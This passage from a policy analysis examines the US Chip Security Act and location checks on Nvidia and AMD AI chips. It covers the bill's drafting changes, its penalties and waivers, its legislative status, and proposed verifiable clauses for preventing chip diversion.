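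A foreign government can refuse entry to US inspectors. Under a policy the US Commerce Department set in October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, Commerce can put the buyer on a list of unverified companies, and after another 60 days it can move the buyer to its trade blacklist. The threat seems to have led to some checks, since Commerce took 27 Chinese organisations off the unverified list in August 2023 after completing checks on them. Nvidia could make a similar threat to customers such as Megaspeed that block its inspections, but it has not published a timetable.

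### One rule for every maker

A location check required only of Nvidia would give buyers who dislike tracking a reason to choose AMD. If Nvidia earns about $12.8 billion a year in profit from Southeast Asia and 5% (an invented share) of that business moved to AMD, Nvidia would lose about $640 million a year. A rule that applied to both companies would prevent that loss.

Regulators have to keep treating chipmakers equally after the law passes. Equal treatment did not last under the DVD licence. If Commerce inspected Nvidia's customers every month and AMD's once a year, the two companies would not be under the same rule in practice.

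Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, objects mainly that American law can't make Huawei check where its chips are. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same controls as weapons, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. European manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the American rules. Congress didn't allow the controls to be eased until a law signed in January 2013.

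The satellite rules are closer to the licence requirement of November 2026 than to a location check. They could stop a sale, or delay it for months, because of a single American component. A location check leaves the sale legal but will still deter some honest buyers, and nobody has published a good estimate of how many.

The former congressman also cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. These figures don't show what a location check would do, because Nvidia was already making almost no data-centre sales in China. The objection would be much stronger if sales of Chinese chips to data centres in Malaysia, Brazil or the Gulf grew quickly after a check became compulsory, and buyers gave the check as the reason.

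### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the most developed attempt to write such a rule. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with Foster as the Democratic co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton, also a Republican, sponsors the Senate version. The original House cosponsors were split about evenly between the parties, according to a list from FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank.

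The wording below comes from the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill on 28 June 2026. Lawmakers circulated a revised version in November, and its wording may differ.

| Question | June 2026 text | Likely effect on the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Which methods count? | Site audits, written declarations by trusted operators, timed signals to a trusted server, or anything else Commerce accepts | Depends almost entirely on Commerce's choice |
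| Must anyone report a failure? | Only if Commerce decides to require it | No automatic duty |
| What are the penalties? | The same as for other export violations | Risks a fine for breaking the rules, not for having a weak check |
| Who tests the methods? | Commerce assesses them, starting on the day the Act becomes law | Need not face an outside attack before Commerce accepts its check |
| Who decides what works? | Commerce, after consulting other departments and the public | Has one main office to persuade |
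| Can it switch off a chip? | The Act doesn't tell Commerce to require this | Loses nothing directly when a chip goes missing |
| Is there a reward? | Commerce may recommend looser export controls for chips with a check | No promise of extra sales |

The declarations in the first row are written statements, which the Act calls attestations, but they are not cryptographic attestations. An American company that runs its own data centre abroad could confirm periodically that all its chips are there. Amazon might therefore only have to sign a statement in Malaysia while a local competitor had to install software. Commerce may also vary the requirements "by geographical region and by party", so the single rule could become several.

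The bill's reporting duty became weaker between August 2025 and June 2026. In the August 2025 version (House Rules Committee, 2025), Commerce "shall" impose a notification duty on everyone licensed to export the chips. In the June 2026 text, it "may" require reports when a check cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden country, and it must allow reasonable time to verify or repair the check. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report from about 1 December, describes the bill as requiring chipmakers to notify the government of suspected diversion. Either later wording restored the duty, or Reuters was summarising an older version.

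The penalties also apply to the wrong event. Breaking the Act or Commerce's rules would count as an export violation, with the same fines. A company that shipped chips without an approved check could face serious penalties, but one that installed an approved check and did nothing when smugglers defeated it would not clearly have broken the law. Netscape was in a similar position after it shipped its weaker browser. Commerce could close this gap by setting a deadline for repairs, but the Act doesn't require it to.

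The bill's most useful test is its requirement that Commerce estimate, in its later assessments, what it would cost to defeat the methods "at-scale". The first of these assessments is due within two years. Microsoft used a similar measure when it planned for attacks on the Xbox One to cost more than the price of ten games. Congress could conclude from an estimate of $50 a chip that a check was nearly worthless, and from one of $20,000 that most smugglers would probably give up. The reports must be unclassified but may have secret annexes, so the public might never see the figure.

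The timetable is slow. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, Commerce's first report to Congress would be due by about July 2027, its draft rules by September and its final rules by December. Commerce would have until the end of 2028 to complete its first assessment of improvements, and could then take up to two more years to require them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that these deadlines are far too long. Commerce could act sooner, but the first requirements must use techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, so a better method that appeared in 2028 would have to wait for the later round of requirements.

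Commerce can also waive any requirement if it finds that the checks unduly burden American competitiveness, are inconsistent with national security, and have left a problem with foreign chips that its other powers haven't solved. It must send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days in advance. These conditions are demanding, but Commerce itself would decide whether they were met, and Nvidia would have a strong reason to supply numbers for the analysis.

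The Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geographical limit on where chips run, or any physical change to the hardware. This avoids Nvidia's objection to remote off switches and makes the bill much easier to pass. It also means the check is not a lock in the usual sense. It can reveal that a chip has moved, but the chip will keep working, and someone has to act on the information. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, under which each advanced processor would have to verify a licence before it could connect. That would be close to Petrie's offline licensing and would meet much stronger opposition.

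The promised reward has shrunk too. According to the findings in a July 2025 draft, also from the House Rules Committee, the checks could allow more flexible export controls and "larger shipments" to partner countries. Under the later text, Commerce would only make recommendations on the subject. A chipmaker weighing lost sales against possible gains would value a recommendation very little.

#### Arguments about the bill

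The supporters' best argument is still that the government cannot send inspectors to the right places if it does not know where the chips are. Huang's admission that smugglers were taking Nvidia's chips made that argument harder to dismiss. In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* (Rocco), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill's inclusion in the Senate's defence package.

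Opponents argue that the technology is unproven, the rules would add costs and uncertainty, and foreign customers would buy elsewhere. Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that tracking would require entirely new technology and would be easy to fool, according to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker. The company announced its monitoring software that December, which undermines its claim about needing new technology more than its claim that tracking would be easy to fool. A check that trusted whatever location the customer typed in would be easy to fool.

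Infobae reports, without giving figures, that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found signals from the chip to be the cheapest method. That is plausible, since an inspector has to return to every site, while a server can time replies from another million chips at little extra cost. Infobae adds that MIT Technology Review considered signals the hardest method to evade. But signal checks still need inspectors. If 1% of 400,000 chips stopped answering in a year because of faults, moves or smuggling, somebody would have to find out what had happened to 4,000 of them.

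The cost ranking says more about which method the government should choose than about how hard Nvidia would work to maintain it.

#### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 3 December 2026. The full House had passed its own defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate's version already included the Act and two other chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Negotiators still had to agree on a final text, which Rehman expected in December.

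The leaders of both parties in the House had backed chip restrictions in the final bill. Tim Scott, whose Senate committee oversees export controls, first signalled his support on the day Huang testified before the committee, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. The White House had helped word the other two bills but had not endorsed the package.

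In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. His group wants tighter controls on AI, and "a couple of the measures" might not include this one. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* notes that a year earlier another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the final defence bill after Huang met Trump. Support was much broader this time. But the final wording mattered as much as passage, because a change from "may" to "shall" would decide whether anyone had to report a failure.

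### Clauses that an outsider could check

Outsiders can't see most of the work a chipmaker does to maintain a restriction, so a general requirement to make an effort is hard to enforce. These clauses require things that an inspector, a journalist or a competitor could verify. Congress could write them into the Act, or Commerce could add them to its rules.

- Before Commerce accepts a check, a tester that Commerce chooses spends a fixed period trying to defeat it. Chipmakers pay into a common fund for this, as the Gujarat factories effectively did, and Commerce publishes the estimated cost of defeating the check on 1,000 chips.
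- The maker repairs a reported flaw within 90 days or explains publicly why it can't. Google's security researchers, who publish flaws after about that long, found that companies took an average of 52 days to fix them in 2021, compared with about 80 days in 2018. A flaw in the chip itself may take longer, so the maker should have to offer some other protection in the meantime, such as more inspections.
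- Each quarter the maker publishes how many chips it exported, how many are enrolled in the check, how many have been silent for more than 30 days, and how many of those it has found. The first two numbers are essential. A report of no failures means little if the check covers only one chip in 25.
- The fine for hiding a failure is at least ten times the fine for reporting one. If regulators expect to catch fewer than one hidden failure in ten, the gap has to be wider.
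- The maker keeps repairing the check for a stated number of years after the last sale. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties begin in December 2027, generally requires at least five years of security updates for connected products. Without such a clause, effort is likely to fall as soon as a new generation of chips replaces the old one.
- Inspectors choose the sites and the servers, and give no more than a day's notice. A customer that refuses twice loses its right to buy, and the maker publishes the number of refusals.
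- Commerce publishes every waiver and every licence that depends on a working check, with the reasons for renewing it after a failure. Anyone could then see whether the government had kept its side of the bargain.
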